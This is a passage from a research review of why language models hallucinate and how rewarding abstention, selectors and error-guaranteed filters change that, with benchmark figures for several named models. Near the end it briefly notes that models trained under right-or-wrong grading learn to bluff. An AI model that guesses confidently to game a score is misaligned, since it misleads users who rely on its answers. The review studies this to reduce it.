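For the million birthdays with *t* = 0.5, a model with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.83, compared with a limit of 0.90. It answers 78% of the questions, and nearly 8% of its answers are false. If it could not distinguish seen from unseen questions, its best score would be 0.80, from answering everything.

Each kind of mistake loses half a point here, but seen questions are four times as common as unseen ones. Raising *a* by ten percentage points therefore lowers the score by 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the same increase in *b*. With *b* at 0.3, the model outscores one that always answers only if *a* is below about 17%. This threshold depends heavily on *t*, the reward for abstaining. At *t* = 0.1, *a* would have to be below 2%, and at *t* = 0.9 the model that abstains does better whatever *a* is.

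### Does the theory blame the wrong thing?

Guo and Li criticize the view that unseen facts explain hallucination, because models still make confident false claims when they are free to abstain. To isolate the problem, they study a *closed world*, in which every claim outside the training data counts as false. A model with unlimited memory would make no errors there, because it would only have to recognize the claims in its training data.

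They prove how much memory this takes when true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. If a model rejects a share *a* of the true claims and accepts a share *b* of the false ones, it needs at least

(1 − *a*) log₂[(1 − *a*)/*b*] + *a* log₂[*a*/(1 − *b*)]

bits per true claim. (This is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the model's verdicts on true and false claims.) The same formula applies to recognizing which people are in the training data, if those people are a random and tiny fraction of everyone a user might name. The table combines it with the expected score for *M* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.5.

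| Seen questions abstained on, *a* | Unseen questions answered, *b* | Minimum bits per person | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.830 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.5 | 0.859 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.870 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.899 |

With *a* at zero, each tenfold reduction in *b* requires another 3.3 bits per person. The gain in score shrinks each time, and lowering *b* from 0.01 to 0.001 would add less than 0.001. Guo and Li make a similar point about training, where optimizing for a low average loss leaves the last few errors uncorrected.

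A model with a low error rate on single claims can also have a high error rate on questions. If it accepts one false birthday claim in a thousand, independently for each date, it will accept at least one of the 365 possible dates for about 31% of strangers.

Guo and Li also ask which errors are best for a model that has limited memory and must state its confidence in each claim. Under cross-entropy loss, the best such model gives high confidence to every fact. It gives most false claims zero confidence and the rest the same confidence as the facts, so a confidence threshold can't reject those remaining false claims without also rejecting the facts.

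Kalai and colleagues partly answer this, because their link between judging and generating does not require any facts to be missing. For questions with one right answer among *C* choices and no option to abstain, they prove that a model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same kind can achieve. If models with too little memory misjudge at least 5% of birthday claims, they must get at least about 10% of birthdays wrong. This accounts for errors from poor memory, but not for why errors persist in models that can abstain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading that rewards guessing.

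Grading that rewards abstention should have different effects under the two explanations. If a model can tell what it doesn't know but guesses because guessing scores higher, such grading should remove most of its false answers while losing few true ones. If it lacks the memory to tell, it can give fewer false answers only by also withholding more true ones. Guo and Li conclude that adjusting a model's outputs after training changes its position on this trade-off but doesn't improve the trade-off itself.

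The explanations are compatible, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* calls the theoretical approaches to hallucination complementary. For arbitrary facts, the missing mass sets the highest possible score, and *a* and *b* determine how far below it a model falls. Guo and Li's criticism is a good reason not to use the limit to predict models' scores.

### The questions that users ask

The Good–Turing estimate gives the missing mass for questions from the same source as the training data, but users may ask about different people. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that users' questions match the training data, and say that error rates may be even higher when they don't.

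The limit depends on the share of questions about people outside the training data. If that share is 60% on a family-history website, the limit at *t* = 0.5 is 0.70. For a celebrity quiz where the share is 2%, it is 0.99. A developer who used the estimate from the million birthdays would expect 0.90 in both cases.

The estimate is still somewhat useful if the two sets of questions are similar. Suppose users ask no question more than twice as often as it appears in the source. The missing mass for user questions is then at most twice the source's, or 0.4, so the limit is at least 0.80. A developer with access to the training data could also sample real user questions and check how many have answers in the data.

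Unusual questions can cause errors even when the answer is easy to infer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, a question that may be rare in training text and may mislead some models. Other questions have no right answer. Kalai and Vempala imagine a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A guess here has no chance of being right, so *q* is zero instead of the usual 1/*m*. The limit stays the same as long as *t* is greater than 1/*m*, because abstaining was already the better choice.

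### One fact in several forms

The theory of arbitrary facts assumes that each fact has only one wording. Suppose the estimated missing mass is 0.3 when every rewording counts as a new question, but 0.2 when all wordings of a fact count as one. At *t* = 0.5, the limit is 0.85 with the first estimate and 0.90 with the second. The correct limit on what the data allow is 0.90, but a model that fails to recognize any new wording can't score more than 0.85.

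Questions can also reverse a fact. If the data include the fact that Ann Lee wrote a thesis called "Slow Rivers", they also contain the answer to who wrote "Slow Rivers". But a model may learn "A is B" and fail to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* in 2023, and Kalai and colleagues list it among suggested causes of hallucination. Suppose 80% of questions are about seen facts, half of those come in reverse, and a model can answer none of the reversed ones. It can then answer only 40% of all questions, and its score is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.70, although the data would allow 0.90.

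This problem mostly does not affect birthdays, because the reversed question, who was born on a given day of the year, has many answers. Among 600,000 people, more than 1,600 were born on a typical day.

### Why models invent references

References to books and articles are a hard case for the theory, because models invent them even though the training text mentions most publications repeatedly. The only publications Kalai and Vempala exclude from that pattern are very recent ones, such as papers published within the last day. Their theorem can treat each type of fact separately, with its own singleton rate, and for references its lower bound on the hallucination rate is close to zero. If the missing mass for references were 0.01, the upper limit on expected score at *t* = 0.5 would be 0.995.

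In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model each gave a different wrong title. None gave the right year, and two named the wrong university. Three replies are too few to show how common such errors are, but a fact like this should appear in many places.

Invented references do not contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but a minimum close to zero does not explain them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited capacity is the cause.

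Guo and Li's analysis shows how this could happen, because plausible titles vastly outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 million real titles and a million billion plausible fakes. A model that recognizes every real title but also accepts one in a million fakes will accept a billion fakes, ten for every real title. If it can't tell the accepted titles apart, one picked at random has a one in eleven chance of being real, and the model should abstain whenever *t* is greater than 0.09. Another ten bits of memory per real title would reduce the accepted fakes to about one for every 100 real titles.

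A simpler remedy is to have the model look up each reference in a database before giving it, and drop any that are not listed. Kalai and Vempala argue that this makes sense even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data, since the problem with references is not a lack of data. A similar database of strangers' birthdays would not supply any missing dates, but the model could use it to check which people were missing, and so answer every question it had seen and abstain on the others.

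## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can check whether rare facts lead to false statements by building training data in which they know how often each fact occurs. Miao and Kearns (2025) did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* to test Kalai and Vempala's theorem that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns call the singleton rate the monofact rate.

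In one experiment, researchers took film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times, so that a few facts became very common and most stayed rare, and drew 10,000 training statements from the result. By changing how uneven the copying was, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%. On each set of statements they trained a *bigram model*, which picks each item in the list based only on the item before it. They then generated 10,000 new statements from the model and counted the false ones.

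The share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, the share of facts that occurred only once, from about 0% when that rate was zero to about 50% when it was 100%. At a singleton rate of 100%, nearly all of a perfectly calibrated model's statements would have had to be false. The lower figure is consistent with the theorem because the bigram models also became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

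Both missing facts and a model's short memory can cause these errors. If two films share a co-star, a bigram model can join the start of a true statement about one film to the end of a true statement about the other. Miao and Kearns found that models which look further back memorize better and hallucinate less. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which uses the singleton rate to estimate the missing mass, cites their simulations as showing that new facts in the training set drive hallucination as the theorem predicts. The simulations do show that more one-off facts lead to more false statements, but part of the effect comes from the bigram model's short memory.

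### Biographies, and the effect of repeating some of them

Miao and Kearns repeated the test on four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2. They fine-tuned each on invented biographies that gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, wrote fewer false biographies, and made fewer mistakes completing prompts such as a name followed by "birthday is".

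The highest singleton rates are hard to connect to the theory. The text describes a pool of 10,000 unique biographies and training samples of 10,000. With independent draws, at most about 37% of the examples would be singletons on average, so a rate of 99.8% requires either a much larger pool or draws that are not independent. In the second case, the singleton rate does not estimate the missing mass.

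Researchers also tried making the models less calibrated on purpose. On data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then showed it 5% of the examples ten times. Its hallucination rate dropped by roughly 40%, while its error rate on prompted questions stayed about level. With ordinary training, that error rate kept falling slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

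Repeating examples late in training helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. The GPT-2 models improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so GPT-2's smaller improvement is the better guide to what developers could expect.

Repetition probably works by making a model more confident of some facts, which it produces more often in place of doubtful ones. This helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but not when a user asks for a stranger's birthday, because repeating other people's biographies does not supply the date. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts everywhere. None of their models had the option of answering "I don't know".

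### How often must a fact occur before a model learns it?

The ideal learner in the theory learns a birthday from one example, but real models usually need more. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and co-authors counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, and found that accuracy rises with the count. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit when each fact appears 100 times.

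Training a model with *differential privacy* makes the problem worse. This method protects privacy by limiting how much any single training example can change the model, which nearly prevents it from learning facts that appear only once. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, report that a fact must recur several times before a model trained this way learns it. Under their stricter privacy settings, models did not learn even facts that appeared much more often.

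One might hope that such a model would simply leave out what it had not learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that it makes false claims instead. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for its original training data. When the model then wrote articles on those topics, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning. The figure was 33.8% with moderate privacy protection and 31.6% with stricter protection. The original model, which had never seen the articles, managed 32.9%, so at the stricter setting fine-tuning on the right articles brought no measurable benefit. (People who rated some of the claims also found more unsupported ones with privacy protection, although they often disagreed with the automatic checker.)

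In the example of the million birthdays, suppose the people who appear once account for 15% of future questions, and a model remembers none of their birthdays. It then lacks the answers to 35% of questions instead of 20%. If abstaining earns a reward of *t* = 0.5, the model's highest possible score drops from 0.90 to 0.825, although the missing mass of the data has not changed.

Frequency can also mislead a model when the prompt contains the correct answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) continued a model's training on sentences about invented people, linking each person to one institution more often than to another. At the strongest setting, 70% of the sentences about a person contained the frequent link and 5% the rare one. The model was then given two short biographies and a question that fitted only one of the two people. The biographies contained everything needed to answer, but how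 often the training sentences had linked a person to an institution still changed which of the two the model preferred. Every run started from the same model and differed only in these frequencies, so they must have caused the shift.

### Can a model tell which of its answers are right?

A model can abstain sensibly only if something distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and co-authors showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability the model gave to the word "True". In larger models, this probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

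Terven and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model's score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 65% of the time on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Random guessing would give 50%.

They then trained a separate *selector* to better judge which answers were right. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, learned to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time on new TriviaQA questions and 79% of the time on NQ-Open. So the question and answer together contain clues to correctness that the model's own judgement of "True" misses.

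Checking for disagreement among a model's repeated answers misses an error when the model gives the same false answer each time, as the privacy-protected models of Ramesh and colleagues tended to do.

Guo and Li tested how limited memory affects the ability to recognize facts. They trained a tiny network, with one parameter per fact, to give high confidence to a list of invented facts and low confidence to invented non-facts. Many non-facts got a confidence near zero, but a visible share got the same high confidence as the facts, as the paper's theorem predicts. Giving the facts more weight in training raised the network's confidence in them and sharply increased the share of non-facts it accepted. Guo and Li suggest that developers put more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The network was far too small to show how large this effect is in a chatbot.

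### Rewarding abstention during training

Most reinforcement learning on factual questions rewards correct answers and treats abstentions and errors alike as failures. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1. This is an error penalty of *L* = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

Two models were trained on one set of questions and tested on four. The table gives averages over the four tests for Llama-3.1-8B without access to documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

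| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Average score at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Imitating "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% | 0.43 |
| Reward that treats abstentions as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% | 0.37 |
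| Separate reward for abstentions | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% | 0.55 |

A model that abstained on every question would score 0.50, and only the last row scores higher. Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong grading predicts the result in the fourth row, where abstentions and errors earned the same reward and abstention quickly disappeared during training.

Teaching by example worked less well. For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, trained the model to reply "I don't know". It learned to abstain on about half the test questions, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way abstained on 91% of the problems, while the model trained with the separate reward abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

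These results bear on whether models guess because guessing is rewarded or because they cannot distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. Compared with the reward that treats abstentions as errors, the separate reward removed about two thirds of Llama's wrong answers and about a sixth of its correct ones. Only about 12% of the removed answers were correct, far below the 50% at which answering would have been worthwhile. For the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the separate reward removed 82% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones, and about 15% of the removed answers were correct. Both models could therefore identify many of their bad guesses, and the incentive made a large difference. They still answered 13–21% of questions wrongly, which suggests that the incentive is only part of the problem.

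Wei and colleagues also tested models with access to documents on difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model with the separate reward abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the rest wrongly, while some other models were wrong nearly every time. These questions resemble the theory's unseen questions, although nobody checked whether the answers were missing from the training data.

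The experiments tested three scores for abstaining, with a correct answer always scoring 1 and an error −1. These scores determine the thresholds in the table.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if more than | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% sure | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, but they score models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model in the last row averages 0.52 and the one in the middle row averages 0.49. The best training reward therefore depends on how much the user values an abstention, as Chow's rule implies.

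### Can one model follow any threshold?

Training with a single penalty prepares a model for a single confidence threshold. A model that could adjust to a threshold stated in the question would be more useful. *I-CALM* (2026) attempts this without training. Its prompt states the payoffs for answering and abstaining, asks the model for its confidence, and includes instructions that favour honesty. But stating a threshold is not always enough. When Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B, without additional training, to answer only above 65% or 85% confidence, it answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong.

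*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several ways to train models to abstain. Two use a confidence score, which comes from either the model itself or a second network. On a set of competition mathematics problems, these models gave fewer false answers as the confidence threshold for answering rose, and none at a threshold of 1, though a model that always abstains would also give none. A third version used no confidence score. Each question included a threshold, and the training rewards depended on it, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold.

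He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and traced it to the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. Suppose four responses are wrong and four are abstentions. The wrong answers score 0.5 points below the average with an error penalty of 1, and 4.5 points below with a penalty of 9. Dividing by the spread turns both differences into −1. The model gets the same signal at either penalty, so it cannot learn to respond differently to the two penalties.

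To fix this, they stop dividing by the spread. Very large penalties then dominate training, since the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 but 99 at a threshold of 0.99. They therefore gradually shrink all the rewards at high thresholds, which does not change when answering is worthwhile.

In one experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstentions increased from about 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy fell short of the target. With an abstention reward of 0.9, these averages imply a score of about 0.85, which is lower than the 0.9 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

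Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with less success. They trained each of four versions three times from different random starting points. Sampling eight responses per group instead of four, showing each question with three thresholds instead of one, and matching the penalty to the stated threshold each raised the average TriviaQA score slightly. In each comparison, however, the change lowered the score in one of the three runs, and the margin of error included zero. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the penalty changed with it.

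These experiments compare versions of the same method, so they do not show that rewarding abstention is useless. All four versions scored far better than the untrained model given a threshold in its prompt. In earlier experiments with the same model, training with a penalty also beat training with right-or-wrong rewards by 0.17 points per question on TriviaQA.

The reward scale may be one reason for the weak results. Terven and colleagues did not divide by the spread, but they gave 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for an error, a difference of one point at every threshold. If all eight responses in a group are answers, that reward gives the same signal whatever the threshold. He and colleagues found that keeping rewards on this scale throughout training can make it harder for a model to learn when to abstain. Another possible reason is the amount of training, since Terven and colleagues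 used only 504 questions.

### Training a selector instead of the model

The selector leaves the model's answers unchanged and shows an answer only if that answer's estimated probability of being right is above the threshold. It did better than reinforcement learning and took less computing time, about 2 hours for three runs compared with 24 hours for twelve. Terven and colleagues also compared it with a filter that uses the model's own probability of "True", after adjusting both on 500 further TriviaQA questions. The table averages results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and gives scores as points above what a model would get by always abstaining.

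| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter on the probability of "True" | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
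| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. Its lead was 0.018 points, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.008, and it led in all three runs. Most of the extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter let through two of 2,000 answers and the selector let through about a fifth.

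On NQ-Open, the selector still scored below a model that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.85, it showed answers to 4.3% of the questions, and a third of those answers were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been. The selector had learned from TriviaQA how its scores relate to accuracy, and that relation did not hold for questions from another source.

Some of the "wrong" answers in the table were right. The grading required an exact match with a listed answer, and a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that it had rejected. Correcting these barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open the selector's score rose to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero, so the experiment does not establish whether its answers there are better than silence. (ChatGPT proposed the corrected grades and one person checked them, which is weaker than a review by two independent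 people.)

### Filters with a guaranteed error rate

A user may want assurance that no more than, say, 10% of the answers shown are wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a filter that provides this. It works with any score of how uncertain an answer is. To get the score in their tests, they sample ten answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how spread out the groups are. They then take a set of questions with known answers and count, for each possible cut-off score, how many of the answers scoring below it are wrong.

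The observed error rate at a cut-off could be low by luck, so the method calculates an upper limit for the true rate and chooses the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is within the target. If no cut-off qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the method either picks a cut-off that meets the target or reports that none qualifies.

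To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate at a single cut-off is at most 5%, a developer using an exact formula needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. A simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou also test requires 600. Using the simpler formula with a 5% target on TriviaQA, they found no cut-off for six of their seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data.

The table gives TriviaQA results for four of the models, using the exact formula. The coverage figures leave out splits where the method found no cut-off.

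| Model | Wrong without a filter | Coverage at a 10% target | Coverage at a 5% target | Splits with no cut-off at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 57% | 30% | 99 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% | 0 of 100 |

The smallest model's coverage fell by more than half when the permitted error rate was halved. The largest model made fewer errors than Llama, but it had to abstain more often at the 5% target because its uncertainty score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

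The guarantee counts a report of "unattainable" as a success, so the cut-offs that the method does find can still miss the target. At a 5% target on another question set, CommonsenseQA, the method found a cut-off for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and on average 5.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. The strict theorem also requires the developer to fix a list of cut-offs in advance and allow for having tried them all. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the data as a cut-off without that allowance, although most of the measured error rates were still within the target.

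The grader's mistakes also carry over to the filter. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if it was worded similarly enough to the listed answer. By that standard, Qwen2.5-3B got only 16% of the questions wrong, whereas exact matching marked 43% of the much larger Qwen3-14B's answers as errors. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests at least one of the graders is very inaccurate. A similarity test could easily accept 3 July when the right date is 3 June.

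Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for more answers. Their guarantee holds only as the number of questions with known answers approaches infinity. With a target error rate of 15%, their filter had an error rate of 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. It answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions, 6 to 7 percentage points more than a filter that used the simpler formula.

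All these guarantees assume that users' questions come from the same source as the questions used to set the cut-off. If a filter is tuned on questions about celebrities, the guarantees don't cover questions about little-known people. The selector's results on NQ-Open show how far performance can fall when the source changes.

Guaranteeing an error rate does not produce the best score either. In the million-birthday example, a perfect filter that allows up to 5% of the answers it shows to be wrong can add guesses until its coverage reaches about 84%, but this lowers its average score at *t* = 0.5 from 0.90 to 0.88. A target for the average error rate allows bad guesses as long as there are enough correct answers to offset them, whereas Chow's rule applies to each answer separately.

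### The limit on expected score remains untested

None of these experiments measures both the missing mass and the best achievable score. Miao and Kearns controlled how often facts occurred, but their models could not abstain, and they did not score answers against an abstention reward. The experiments on rewards, selectors and filters measured abstention, but the researchers had not counted the facts in the models' original training data. Terven and colleagues could not rule out that their test questions appeared in Qwen's training data. When one of these models answers wrongly, the fact may have been missing from its training data, or the model may have failed to retain it from training.

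The invented biographies could support a direct test. Researchers who generate the whole population know which people are missing from the training sample, so they can calculate the missing mass exactly instead of estimating it. If it were 0.28, close to the singleton rate in the repetition experiment, the limit at *t* = 0.5 would be 0.86. They could then train a model on the sample, reward it for abstaining, and ask it for birthdays. From its answers, they could measure how far its score falls below the limit and how much of the gap comes from forgetting birthdays in the sample, abstaining on people it knows, and inventing dates for people it has never seen.

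## What tests of released models show

Outsiders rarely know which facts were in a released model's training data, but they can count how often the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains. Kalai and colleagues did this for two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). They did not tell the models how they would score the answers.

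GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the other 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got about 5 more right and 56 more wrong. It would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but its selective accuracy is about 21%, against 43% for GPT-5-mini.

A very small reward for abstaining moves GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a reward of *t*, GPT-5-mini averages 0.160 + 0.632*t* and o4-mini averages 0.206 + 0.026*t*. The two are equal when *t* is about 0.076, which corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.08. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice if a false answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. At *t* = 0.5, GPT-5-mini averages 0.48 and o4-mini averages 0.22, both below the 0.50 that a model would get by never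 answering.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives somewhat different figures for the same test, and Kalai and colleagues reprinted them in their plain-language article. In these figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The corresponding figures for o4-mini were 24%, 75% and 1%. The ranking again reverses with a reward of only about 0.04 for abstaining. The newer model's abstention rate differs by 11 percentage points between the two sets of figures, which suggests that abstention rates depend a good deal on how testers run the model.

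### Telling the model how it will be scored

GPT-5-mini scored lower on accuracy partly because the prompt did not say that accuracy was the goal. An open rubric states the scoring rule in the question, so Kalai and colleagues reran the test with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
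| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now has the higher accuracy. It answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only 6 more right, so its extra guesses were right roughly 9% of the time. Abstaining on those questions earlier was therefore the better choice for anyone who values an abstention at more than about 0.09. A guess at a stranger's birthday is right 0.3% of the time, so on many of these questions the model must have had some clue or only a few possible answers.

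Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again on all 4,326 questions. With this method, a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

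These are the average scores, first without the consistency check and then with it:

| Model | No rule stated, *L* = 0 | No rule stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
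| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns score the same responses in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The remaining responses are abstentions, to within a point or two of rounding.

| Model, no rule stated | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% |
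| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| with the check | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| with the check | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude's. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who reports plain accuracy would lose 3 to 13 points by adopting it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score.

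That last result is a little weaker than it looks. When the rule forbids abstaining, the check cannot be used to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced it with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at *L* = 0 come from that step. At *L* = 1, the check already improves scores without any stated rule (second column of scores), so a penalty alone would be enough to make developers want the check.

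Stating the rule also lets a model adapt to it. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on a third of the questions, raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when told to guess.

The models abstained more as the penalty increased, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than always abstaining. A score below zero means selective accuracy is below the threshold. So at a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, although the question offered 75% credit for abstaining.

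Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and caution against treating the results as a controlled comparison between them. (There is also some doubt about one of the versions, because *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes for the code, has GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.)

A more serious objection is that people who use chatbots rarely state a threshold. A model could follow a stated threshold of 90% perfectly and still fail to apply one when a user asks about a drug dose without stating it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test could hide its penalties and vary them with the context, to check whether a model can estimate how serious an error would be.

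### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues also examined how four influential leaderboards treat "I don't know". HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test. Together the four cover ten different tests, on subjects including graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair.

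Nine of the ten benchmarks give abstentions essentially no credit. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. A grader that follows them could well score "I don't know" lower than an invented answer.

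Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that may fail is still useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature. That seems right where a failed attempt is easy to detect. A programmer can run the code, but someone who reads a false date has no similar way to check it. The case for changing the scoring to give credit for abstaining is therefore stronger for factual questions than for all ten benchmarks alike, although a model trained to bluff on one kind of task might also bluff on others.

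### Hard questions with a penalty for errors

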